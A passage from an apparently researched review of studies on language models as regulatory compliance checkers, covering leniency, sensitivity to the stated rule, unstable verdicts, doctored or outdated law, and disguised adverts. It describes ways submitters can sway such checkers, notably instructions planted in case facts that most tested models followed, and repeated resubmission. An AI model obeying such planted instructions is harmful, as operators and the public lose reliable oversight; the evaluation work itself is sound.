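They don't report false approval rates, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They sorted the scores into two groups, with 4 and 5 counting as compliant, and reported each model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false approvals and false rejections. About 43% of the individual human scores were 4 or 5. If the median human score was 4 or 5 for the same share of excerpts, then o3 mini's F1 score of 0.736 implies that it approved about half of the violating excerpts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.911, the false approval rate would be at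 most about 15%, and probably lower, since its errors were mostly on the strict side.

Lenient models also tended to agree with each other. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini had a kappa of 0.92, well above either model's agreement with the experts. An organisation that ran both and relied on their matching verdicts would become more confident in the verdicts without making them much more accurate, which is the danger Gur-Arieh and colleagues described.

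Instructing GPT-4o to be harsher made it less lenient on average but worse at telling good documents from bad ones. Marino and colleagues replaced an instruction to be rigorous and fair with one to be critical and harsh. GPT-4o had scored an average of 0.46 points above the experts, and the harsh instruction cut this to 0.13. But its weighted kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average distance from the experts' score, in either direction, grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points. The correlation between its ranking of the excerpts and the experts' ranking also fell, from 0.84 to 0.79, which would not have happened if the instruction had lowered every score by the same amount. An operator who wants fewer false approvals might do better to keep the original instruction and require a higher score for approval.

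In another variant, GPT-4o judged compliance without the text of the AI Act. Its agreement with the experts fell sharply, to a kappa of 0.654, and it became even more lenient. But it kept much of its agreement with them, so its verdicts can't have come entirely from the text supplied.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) found a case where giving a checker more law made it more lenient towards hidden advertising. The study used 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands, where the advertising code requires them to disclose paid promotion. Of these, 592 were properly labelled adverts, 127 were hidden adverts and 424 were ordinary posts. The researchers removed the labels so that the models had to recognise adverts from the rest of the text.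 Experts had sorted the hidden adverts from the ordinary posts with an agreement (alpha) of 0.74, leaving aside the posts they were unsure about.

The main models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, small, cheap versions of 2025 models. Each received either the names of the two relevant advertising codes, their full text, or the full text with official explanations. Treating a hidden advert as an ordinary post is a false approval here, and treating an ordinary post as an advert is a false rejection.

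| Model and material supplied | False approvals (hidden adverts missed) | False rejections (ordinary posts flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, names only | 9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, full text | 7% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text and explanations | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-5 nano, names only | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-5 nano, full text | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano, text and explanations | 24% | 8% |

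The extra material made little difference to Gemini's verdicts. It led GPT-5 nano to label fewer posts as adverts, so the model missed nearly twice as many hidden ones but made slightly fewer false rejections. Gui and colleagues suggest that the models rely mainly on promotional language they learned to recognise in training. A much simpler program that weighs which words appear missed only 14% of the hidden adverts but wrongly flagged 27% of the ordinary posts.

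All of them did worse on 95 posts that the experts had disagreed on or been unsure about. The best F1 score fell from 0.93 on the full set to 0.80 on these posts, and the simple program's fell from 0.88 to 0.57. The models also received no pictures, which often contain the evidence of sponsorship.

### Finding a violation that nobody has pointed to

The tests so far gave the model the rule to apply. A compliance officer reading a long document often has to work out which of many rules applies to each passage, and most passages will comply. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *COMPLIBENCH*, using company guidelines instead of law. They simulated 318 conversations between customers and the service agents of airlines, healthcare companies and insurers, with an average of about 17 turns and between three and four violations per conversation. For each of the agent's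 replies, the model being tested had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

Their method avoids the problem of expert disagreement. The simulated agent was a language model, and the researchers secretly replaced some of its guidelines with altered versions. Any reply governed by an altered guideline was a violation. They kept an alteration only if a language model acting as a compliance judge missed the resulting violation, so the miss rates below are probably higher than for typical violations.

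| Model | Healthcare violations missed | Insurance violations missed | Airline violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 43% | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 5% | 5% | 9% |

Models have improved greatly since 2024, so results from GPT-4o are a poor guide to what a current model would miss. But models still had difficulty judging whole conversations. Gemini 3 Pro got every guideline and every verdict right in only 49% to 57% of conversations, depending on the industry, and GPT-5 in 28% to 47%. Much of the difficulty is that a single mistake in any reply makes the whole conversation count as wrong. If a checker judged each of 17 replies correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole conversation right only about 42% of the time. The same applies to a long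 prospectus or technical file that has to satisfy many separate requirements.

Yang and colleagues read through GPT-5's mistakes. The most common cause was choosing the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57% of its errors on compliant replies and 70% of the violations it missed. In a missed violation, the agent's faulty behaviour typically resembled something that was correct at a different stage of the conversation, and GPT-5 matched it to that stage. Among the remaining errors, GPT-5 tended to be too strict with compliant replies, for instance by demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase, and too lenient with violations, accepting behaviour that was similar but not equivalent to what the guideline required. Raising or lowering the threshold for approval would fix only one of these problems and make the other worse.

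Yang and colleagues describe missed violations as the main weakness of most models, but in their own results two of the stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher on violations than on compliant replies in nearly every comparison. This is partly because a verdict on a compliant reply counted as correct only if the model also named the right guideline, while a violation only had to be flagged. For the same reason, the results can't be used to calculate a false rejection rate.

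Before special training, Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, missed about 70% of the violations. After training on 1,400 airline examples made in the same way as the test, it missed only 11% to 13%, including in healthcare and insurance, which were not in its training data. The trained model did better than GPT-5, but it may have learned to recognise the kind of violation this method produces, and real employees may break the rules in other ways.

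### Correct verdicts with the wrong law

A checker can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Gui and colleagues had two assistants with legal training read the explanations that Gemini and GPT-5 nano gave for 60 of the Instagram posts. When the models had only the names of the advertising codes, about 80% of the explanations cited no specific provision, and 6% to 7% cited law that doesn't exist. Supplying the text of the codes almost eliminated the invented law, but 6% to 11% of the explanations still misinterpreted the provisions they cited. These rates are rough because agreement between the assistants about the errors was low (alpha of 0.37).

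Faulty explanations appeared even where the labels were nearly always right. With only the names of the codes, Gemini recognised 94% of the properly disclosed adverts, but in a sample of its explanations for such adverts, 17% misread the law and 9% relied on law that doesn't exist. A senior scholar of Dutch advertising law examined four explanations from the models that had the full text, and compared them to the work of a rather poor first-year law student. All four mentioned the article that defines advertising, but they didn't work through its conditions systematically, and one cited an irrelevant article.

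Citing the wrong provision as the reason for a verdict matters most to honest submitters, because it gives them little help in correcting an advert or contesting the decision.

The same weakness appeared in longer documents in the written part of the Polish exam. Each model had to write a judgment in a procurement dispute, and the official examining committee marked it out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30 and Bielik scored 8. All three got zero for their use of legal provisions. Claude's ruling was formally correct, but its reasoning cited articles that don't exist and misapplied others. GPT-4.1's judgment was fluent but addressed a legal problem that the case did not contain. The committee noted that the judgments looked sound at first but were seriously flawed on closer reading.

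Karp and colleagues then gave the same three judgments to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85 points. It gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions, where the committee had given zero. With a pass mark of 50, all three were false approvals, including one that the committee considered fit only for disqualification. Three documents are far too few to estimate a rate, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But the result is a reason to be wary of checkers that assess a polished document as a whole, since GPT-4o had the correct analysis and still passed all three.

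A newer model did much better as a marker in the AI Act contest. Virgolin and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether each answer contained each required point, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions. The model was more advanced and its task was much narrower, so it isn't clear which made the difference. An organisation can write specific criteria in advance for a fixed requirement, such as the FCA's risk warning, but not for every way a new advert might mislead.

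### Scores from late 2026

AI companies now sell their newest models for legal work. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), for example, presents a version of GPT-6 Astra with settings and tools for law firms and their software vendors. Scores for such models on general legal benchmarks are easier to find than tests of their compliance verdicts.

LegalBench, the best-known older benchmark, no longer separates the best models. It is a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks that researchers published in 2023. On October 1, 2026, the three leading models all scored between 88.3% and 88.6%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*.

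Harvey, a company that builds AI tools for lawyers, has published a harder test in which models carry out long legal tasks and graders mark the results against expert checklists. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran its version in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 93.6% of the requirements but satisfying every requirement in only 14.2% of the tasks. Of the 28 models, 13 didn't complete a single task.

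November's models show the same pattern on a revised version of the test, whose scores are not comparable with July's. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra on a medium setting fully completed 8.1% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 on its maximum setting fully completed 7.2%. Both appear to meet about 91% of the individual requirements. Vals AI, which runs the test separately, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 5.0% on November 19. Other systems ranked well above these two models, so these scores are not the upper limit of what AI could do in late 2026.

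The low completion rates make the models look worse than they are, for the same reason as in the long conversations. A model with an independent 91% chance of meeting each of 25 requirements would meet all of them only about 9% of the time. The models in this test also produce legal work rather than approve or reject someone else's, so the test doesn't measure false approval or false rejection rates.

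They do suggest that strong models still leave things out of long legal tasks. How much such omissions would affect a checker's verdict depends on how many defects the submission has. Suppose a checker overlooks one requirement in ten, at random. It will almost certainly reject an advert with five separate defects, because it needs to find only one of them. If the advert has a single defect, the checker will approve it about 10% of the time.

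## Do the verdicts follow from the rule?

A checker can reach the right verdict without applying the rule in its instructions. It may rely on what it learned about the law in training, or it may react to features that often accompany a violation, such as promotional language in an Instagram post. GPT-4o, for instance, kept much of its agreement with the experts on the EU's AI Act even when Marino and colleagues withheld the Act's text. These shortcuts may do no harm on routine paperwork, but a checker that relies on its training will keep applying an old rule after the law changes, and one that reacts to surface features depends on text that the submitter can rewrite.

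### Deleting, swapping and reversing the rule

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the rule by asking for a verdict on the same case before and after changing the rule. They deleted the rule, swapped it for one from a different field, or reversed it by turning "must" into "must not". For the brewery, this would mean judging the same advert under the FCA's rule on risk warnings, under no rule, under a data protection rule, and under a rule that adverts must not carry the warning.

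*Rule sensitivity* is how often the verdict changes. If V(d, R) is the verdict on document d under rule R, and R′ is the altered rule, each comparison scores:

change = 1 if V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′), and 0 otherwise

Rule sensitivity is the average of these scores. It is 0 if no alteration changes a verdict and 1 if every alteration does. Computing it doesn't require knowing which verdicts are correct, so an organisation can run the test on its own documents before using a checker.

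The test covered 3,946 cases from 20 domains, including data protection, money laundering, the AI Act and the content policies of Reddit and GitHub. About half of the cases were violations. Four of the five models were general-purpose. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, is a guard model, trained specifically to flag unsafe content.

| Model | Changed when rule deleted | Changed when rule swapped | Changed when rule reversed | All comparisons | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
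|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The general-purpose models were right about 90% to 92% of the time. Removing the rule lowered their accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, and two of them did slightly better without it. Llama Guard checks for 14 fixed categories of harmful content, and it judged almost every case compliant whatever rule it received. It is therefore unsuited to this task, and the other four models are better evidence.

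### Cases that can be decided without the rule

How worrying these figures are depends on how often the verdict should have changed. Sadhu and colleagues compare them with roughly 50%, the rate they would expect if the verdicts before and after the alteration were unrelated. That rate isn't a target, because a checker's verdicts shouldn't change at random.

A low figure for deletion is not a fault, since a lawyer without a copy of the GDPR would still recognise most breaches of it. The swap is a better test, because the models had to judge whether the case complied with "the stated rule". A hospital that leaks patient records breaks health privacy law but probably not a rule about electronic money, so a model that took the question literally would have changed many of its verdicts on violations, though not all, since some of the 20 domains overlap. Reversing an obligation should also change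 verdicts, but it changed only 6% to 14% of them.

However, the test has a serious problem. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about 50 words. If the important clause came later, the prompt omitted it, so the model couldn't have responded to a change in it. Where the word "must" came after the cut, the original and reversed prompts may have been identical. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first, and all five date from 2024.

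Sadhu and colleagues tested the objection that most cases don't need the rule. For each model, they picked out the cases it judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. These were only 2% to 5% of the total for the general-purpose models. In these cases, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts, compared with 8% to 12% overall. The published range of 0.73 to 1.00 includes Llama Guard, which would have scored 1.00 by chance. They conclude that the models track the rule much more closely in cases they would get wrong without it.

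I think this is partly right, but the way they selected the cases explains much of the increase. They chose cases where removing the correct rule had already changed the verdict, and swapping the rule also removes the correct one. The rates expected by chance were 67% to 72%, and only one of the four models clearly exceeded its chance rate. Reversing the rule changed 33% to 52% of verdicts in this group, although there were only 31 to 53 cases per model.

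Rule sensitivity also depends on the kind of case. Llama-3.3-70B had a sensitivity of 8% in the main test but 32% on a set of questions about whether a contract excerpt supports a given statement, where it was right 79% of the time. On two LegalBench tasks its sensitivity was 26%, but its accuracy was no better than guessing, so some of the changes in its verdicts may have been noise. Low sensitivity on one set of documents therefore doesn't show that a model generally disregards rules.

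Asking the models to copy out the most relevant clause before answering did not significantly improve any model's accuracy on the cases where the rule had seemed to make no difference, and Qwen2.5-7B became 2.8 points less accurate. The two Llama models had little room to improve, though, because they were already right on about 92% of these cases.

If the rule contributed so little, most of the accuracy must have come from what the models already knew and from the description of the case. These tests used independent descriptions of what somebody had done, but in a real check the submitter writes the description.

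### Violations that are recognisable from their vocabulary

A companion audit by the same team, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), helps explain how a checker can do well without the rule. The team built a simple program that rates cases by which words appear in them, without access to the rule. Its score is how often it rates a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.896 on the collection behind the deletion test and 0.957 on AIReg-Bench, the technical documentation that Marino and colleagues used to compare models with legal experts.

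They judged that four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined, including AIReg-Bench, cannot show whether a checker applies the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score on AIReg-Bench therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that it matched the experts by counting words. COMPLIBENCH, the collection of customer-service conversations from Yang and colleagues, was a borderline case.

The likely cause is how people build these collections. If the writer decides that a case will be a violation and then describes it, the decision affects the choice of words. Even reports of real enforcement carry such traces. When the team removed a field that stated each case's outcome, such as a fine, their own detector's score fell only from 0.968 to 0.952. A submitter who wants approval has a strong reason to avoid leaving these traces, so a checker that depends on them could do much worse in use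 than in testing.

Sadhu and colleagues also tested two kinds of fast detector: guard models, which read the text in a single pass, and activation probes, which look for signs of a violation in another model's internal values as it processes the text. The accuracy of all the detectors stayed the same when the team deleted, shuffled or replaced the rule, which the team calls "rule blindness". Some guard models could not have responded to these changes, because they have fixed categories and never receive the rule. But one guard model, Latent Policy Guard, does read a custom policy. It identified the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when the team replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct.

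One test pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so that detectors can't get the answer from vocabulary alone. For example, one rule might require a firm to delete customer data within 90 days, and another might require it to keep the data for at least a year. Keeping data for 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, while deleting it after 30 days does the opposite. A detector that reads only the scenario, or only the rule, can't do better than chance. The fast detectors all scored at chance, but models that reasoned step by step did better.

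This is the audit's most useful finding, because it suggests that rule blindness is a weakness of quick verdicts more than of language models in general. But quick verdicts are also the cheapest, which matters to a platform that has to review millions of adverts a day.

### Naming a rule and relying on it

A checker can cite the right law in its reasons even if its verdict doesn't depend on that law, as Latent Policy Guard did. An operator therefore can't rely on the checker's stated reasons to detect the problem.

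In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether verdicts follow from the rule, using seven open models and four collections of legal questions. For example, a model might decide whether the facts of a case violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. When told to name the governing authority, the models named the correct one 67% to 100% of the time. Changing the authority changed the verdict in 30% to 77% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, 43% to 50% of contract questions, and 0% to 22% of questions about what an earlier court had decided.

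These figures overstate the problem. In half of the human rights cases, the original article had not been violated, and the facts may not have violated the second article either, so even a perfect model might change only about half of its verdicts. For the questions about earlier decisions, the team replaced only the precedent's name, so the models may have been able to answer correctly from the surrounding text. The models did respond to more than wording. In one set of human rights cases, changing the article changed 31% to 59% of the verdicts, while rephrasing the question changed 14% to 23%. Each comparison used only about 30 cases.

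The same models were more responsive to an instruction, placed in the facts of a case, to reach a particular verdict. Five of them gave that verdict in 73% to 96% of cases. They would have reached some of those verdicts anyway, so the instruction's true effect was smaller. Still, submitters typically provide the facts, so they could include such an instruction.

People's stated reasons aren't fully reliable either. *Judge AI* (2026) uses a GPT model to repeat an experiment in which sympathy for one side appears to have influenced human judges' decisions, though the judges avoided mentioning it. The model cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. This makes the model's explanations look more legalistic, but that alone doesn't show what produced its decisions.

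Better evidence comes from changing the law and seeing whether the decisions change. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares models with human judges from another experiment, and reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro follow the law "religiously". Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in 92% of cases and GPT-4o in 90%, and the reasoning models did markedly better than the judges. So the low rule sensitivity of small models from 2024 is a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would apply a clearly stated rule. But a court case typically gives the model the legal dispute and arguments from both sides, whereas a compliance checker usually receives one side's document and has to find the problem itself.

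### Different answers to the same question

Even a checker that reads the rule may not give the same verdict twice. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 500 US appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. One model summarised the facts and the best argument for each side, and other models then said who should win. Each model answered each question 20 times, with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero.

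Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was inconsistent on 14 of the 50 questions it received, but users couldn't turn off its randomness. The cause of the inconsistency is uncertain because the companies do not publish how they run these models. Tiny rounding differences between computers may occasionally change the answer when a decision is close.

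A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. In one free speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary, and the models' answers differed on that point. These cases fall in what Hart called the penumbra, and experienced judges had disagreed about them. A clear breach, such as an advert with no risk warning, would probably produce far fewer contradictions.

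Using several models would reduce the problem somewhat, because the models were unstable on mostly different questions. All three main models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions.

Unstable verdicts make it worthwhile for a submitter to send the same content again. Suppose a checker rejects an unlawful advert 14 times out of 20. If each verdict is independent, a submitter who sends the advert three times has about a 66% chance of at least one approval, without rewriting it or learning how the checker works. In the Tech Transparency Project's test, Facebook approved an alcohol advert it had previously rejected, which is what an outside observer would see in such a case.

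Rewording a question affects the judgment more than repeating it does, at least in older models. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss. In one, a driver claimed for a damaged GPS device, and the answer depended on whether ordinary people would call it a car "accessory". The team asked each question in nine ways, for instance by reversing the order of "yes" and "no" or asking whether the driver was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment all nine times.

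That number makes the better models look less reliable than they were. Many of the 15 were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose these because some judges had attributed the usefulness of language models to the huge amount of text they were trained on. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, would confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues also describe a follow-up study in which changes in wording had relatively little effect on the answers of GPT-5 with reasoning, although those answers still didn't correlate well with those of ordinary people.

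One worry is "prompt shopping", in which somebody with an interest in the outcome rephrases the question until the model gives the desired answer. In a compliance check, the operator normally writes the question, so a submitter can't do this directly but can vary the description of the facts. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tests something close to that by rewriting the scenarios in LegalBench tasks in ordinary language, either calm or distressed, without changing the instructions or the scoring. The effects on three frontier models ranged from almost none to significant, so an operator can't assume that rewording won't affect a strong model. If a checker responds better to professional phrasing, an honest business that can't afford a lawyer might also be at a disadvantage.

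*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) defends the use of models to interpret legal language, partly because people disagree with one another much more than models do. In one dataset, three 2025 models differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points, about as much as a typical individual did (21 to 23). The paper also argues that we can decide when to distrust a model because we can measure its uncertainty. These are good replies to anyone who compares models with an imaginary, perfectly consistent judge, but they are less reassuring when submitters adapt to the checker. Submitters can exploit inconsistency by resubmitting the same document until it passes. Consistency also helps them, because anyone who discovers a mistake the checker always makes can use it to pass.

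### False authority

A checker that follows the law it is given has a different weakness, because that law may be wrong. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, for instance whether a later act repeals an earlier one or extends its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the two relevant documents, and then with altered versions of them. The alterations changed details such as dates, exceptions and which provision takes priority, but did not directly state a wrong answer. The researchers told the models they could disregard material that seemed misleading.

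GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 63% of the questions correctly from memory, 93% with the correct documents and 13% with the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71%, 98% and 14%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the altered documents led the models to wrong answers rather than just confusing them.

A lawyer with a doctored copy of a regulation might make the same mistakes, and we generally want a checker to prefer the supplied text to its memory, which may be out of date. The result is still troubling because the models got questions wrong that they could otherwise answer correctly. GPT-OSS 20B's score also fell from 88% with the correct documents to about 36% when the researchers had altered only a fifth of the passages.

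Molfetta and colleagues' figures only weakly support their claim that larger models are more easily misled. With altered documents, the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS scored almost the same (13.7% and 13.4%), and the larger of two Qwen models did slightly better than the smaller one. The most resistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 32%, and it made the least use of the correct documents. Relying on the supplied text seems to improve a model's answers when the text is right but worsen them when it is wrong.

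An organisation can protect the official text of a regulation by giving it to the checker directly. But submissions often contain legal material too, such as a lawyer's opinion or a statement of which exemption applies. If the checker gives this material the same authority as the regulation, the submitter sets part of the rule it is judged by. Even an honest business can do this by attaching bad legal advice.

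### Outdated law

Law can also be wrong because it is out of date. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used internet technical standards because the publisher keeps an official record of replacements. They gave each model the titles, dates and summaries of both documents and, in some versions of the test, a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

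With a correct record, the four models each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

| Model | No record | Faulty record | Faulty record, labelled as an unverified note | Faulty record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
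|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the faulty record than with no record, even though it still had the documents that revealed the problem. Most of the missed citations passed without comment, so the output gave a reader no reason to check them. When "in force" was replaced with "no replacement recorded", which was true, the models still missed most of the citations they had caught only without the record. The drop also appeared when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the record. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were so few documents.

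Warning the models helped all of them except Gemma. They mostly went back to behaving as if they had no record, and did not get better at weighing the record against the documents. For example, with the record but no warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of 48 older documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced. With the warning, it wrongly flagged eight, the same number as with no record.

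Without a record, the models seem to have relied partly on how similar the two documents looked. When the titles were nearly identical, they caught at least 29 of 33 replacements. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 but Gemma only 2. A new law often has a different title from the law it replaces, so results for real statutes could be worse.

An outdated record of the rules can cause either kind of error. A checker whose instructions lack FINRA's new exception will reject lawful projections, and one that still applies an old rule after a regulator tightens it will approve adverts that have become unlawful. Submitters also supply information about which rules are current. For example, a technical file may name the standard a product meets and state that that standard is current. A checker that accepts this statement may overlook evidence against it elsewhere in the file.

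## What happens to accuracy when submitters write to get past the checker?

The tests described so far mostly used content whose writers had no reason to deceive a checker. When submitters do try to deceive it, the effect on accuracy depends on how far they go, from disguising a claim once to revising it after every rejection. There is much more evidence about single attempts than about repeated revision.

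### Disguised claims in online shops

Sellers on Chinese shopping platforms sometimes disguise unlawful health claims so that they get past automated review but shoppers still understand them. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from such platforms, covering six kinds of product, including weight-loss aids, health supplements and products that supposedly make people taller. Working with advertising experts, the researchers wrote a set of rules for each kind of product, based on Chinese advertising law. They then gave the rules to 26 models and asked which violations, if any, each item contained.

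An item can break several rules at once, so the study uses two measures of accuracy. Full accuracy is the share of items for which the model's list of violations exactly matches the correct one. Partial accuracy is the share for which the two lists have at least one entry in common. "No violation" counts as an entry. Three experts did the same task for comparison.

| | Best model, partial | Experts, partial | Best model, full | Experts, full |
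|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 55% (DeepSeek-R1) | 69% | 32% (GPT-4.1) | 57% |
| Images | 59% (Claude 3.7) | 69% | 27% (GPT-4o) | 51% |

The experts did better than every model but got the exact list right only about half the time. Their agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.69 for texts and 0.75 for images, high enough only for tentative conclusions.

These figures include errors other than false approvals. A model that names the wrong violation scores zero on both measures, although a platform would still have rejected the advert. Other errors are rejections of compliant items. A partial accuracy of 55% therefore doesn't mean that the model would have approved 45% of the unlawful adverts.

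We can also infer little from these figures about accuracy on ordinary traffic, because of how Xu and colleagues chose the items. They started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images, removed duplicates and drew a varied sample. They then ran models of different sizes on the sample and discarded every item on which all the models gave the same answer. This made the test harder, as they intended. Suppose models agree on 800 of a platform's 1,000 adverts and are right about 95% of those, but are right about only 55% of the other 200. Their accuracy on the whole platform would be 87%, but their accuracy on a test built from the disagreements would be 55%.

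The same filter removed any item on which every model made the same mistake. These items matter a great deal to a platform because a second model would not catch the mistake. The benchmark can therefore compare models on difficult cases, but its scores can't be converted into error rates for a real shop.

Trouble applying the rules caused more of the errors than disguise did. In 79 of the 100 GPT-4o image mistakes that the researchers examined, the model detected the relevant content but failed to connect it to a rule or misunderstood the rule. Missing or altered information and distorted pictures accounted for only 17. GPT-5 had a similar weakness in the customer-service conversations of Yang and colleagues, where it missed most of the violations it did because it chose the wrong guideline.

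Clearer rules seemed to help. When Xu and colleagues merged overlapping rules into a single list of 26 categories, GPT-4o's full accuracy on images rose from 27% to 60%. Some of this gain is automatic, because an answer has fewer ways to be nearly right when the categories overlap less. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Adverts that look like ordinary posts

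A covert advert hides the fact that it is an advert. For *CHASM* (2026), Zheng, Hu and colleagues collected 4,992 posts from Rednote, a Chinese social media platform where people often recommend products. After the researchers removed the openly labelled adverts, annotators judged 612 of the posts (12.3%) to be covert adverts. Another 1,127 were ordinary posts about products, which are easy to mistake for adverts.

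The collection includes thousands of ordinary posts, so both kinds of error can be estimated. Zheng and colleagues report each model's precision, which is the share of flagged posts that were covert adverts, and its recall, which is the share of covert adverts that it flagged. The figures below are calculated from these and the base rate. A false approval is a covert advert that the model did not flag.

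| Model | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown examples | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3, shown examples | 39% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on similar posts | 27% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught nearly all the covert adverts but also flagged about a third of the ordinary posts. In 1,000 posts with the same share of covert adverts, it would flag about 113 covert adverts and about 300 ordinary posts. A platform could hardly remove all the flagged posts automatically, but it could send them to human reviewers.

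Zheng and colleagues recommend training a small open model because the trained Qwen2.5-7B had the best F1 score (0.76, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o). It scored higher because it raised far fewer false alarms, and ordinary posts greatly outnumber adverts in this collection. But it missed 27% of the covert adverts, while GPT-4o missed only 16%, so a consumer regulator might reasonably prefer GPT-4o.

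The actual rates of false approval may be higher than the table suggests. The study defines a post as a covert advert only if its author stands to receive money from the brand. The five student annotators couldn't see any payments and had to infer them from the post. If an advert fooled them, the collection lists it as an ordinary post, and a model that approves it is marked correct. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), was 0.65 before the researchers introduced majority votes for difficult posts.

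We also don't know how hard the people who wrote the covert adverts were trying to get past software. They had to fool readers, but they may never have thought about Rednote's automated checks.

### Disguised requests about financial rules

In other tests, researchers produce the disguised content themselves, so they know what it hides. *FinRegGuard* contains 100,000 machine-generated examples based on 75 US regulatory documents. Each pairs a request meant to evade a financial rule with a compliant response. The study tested five small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

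It scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a model's verdicts match the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of violations the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of compliant items it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. A model that approves everything gets 0 by convention, even if its plain accuracy is 99% because only 1% of items are violations.

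The best MCC from instructions alone was 0.443. If a test had equal numbers of violating and compliant items, and a model was wrong equally often about each, that score would mean it misjudged about 28% of them. Training on labelled examples raised Gemma3-4B's MCC from 0.126 to 0.581, which on the same assumptions would cut its error rate from about 44% to 21%.

Models trained on labelled examples averaged 0.434, while those trained to prefer good responses over bad ones averaged 0.112. An organisation therefore can't assume that extra training on compliance material will improve its checker.

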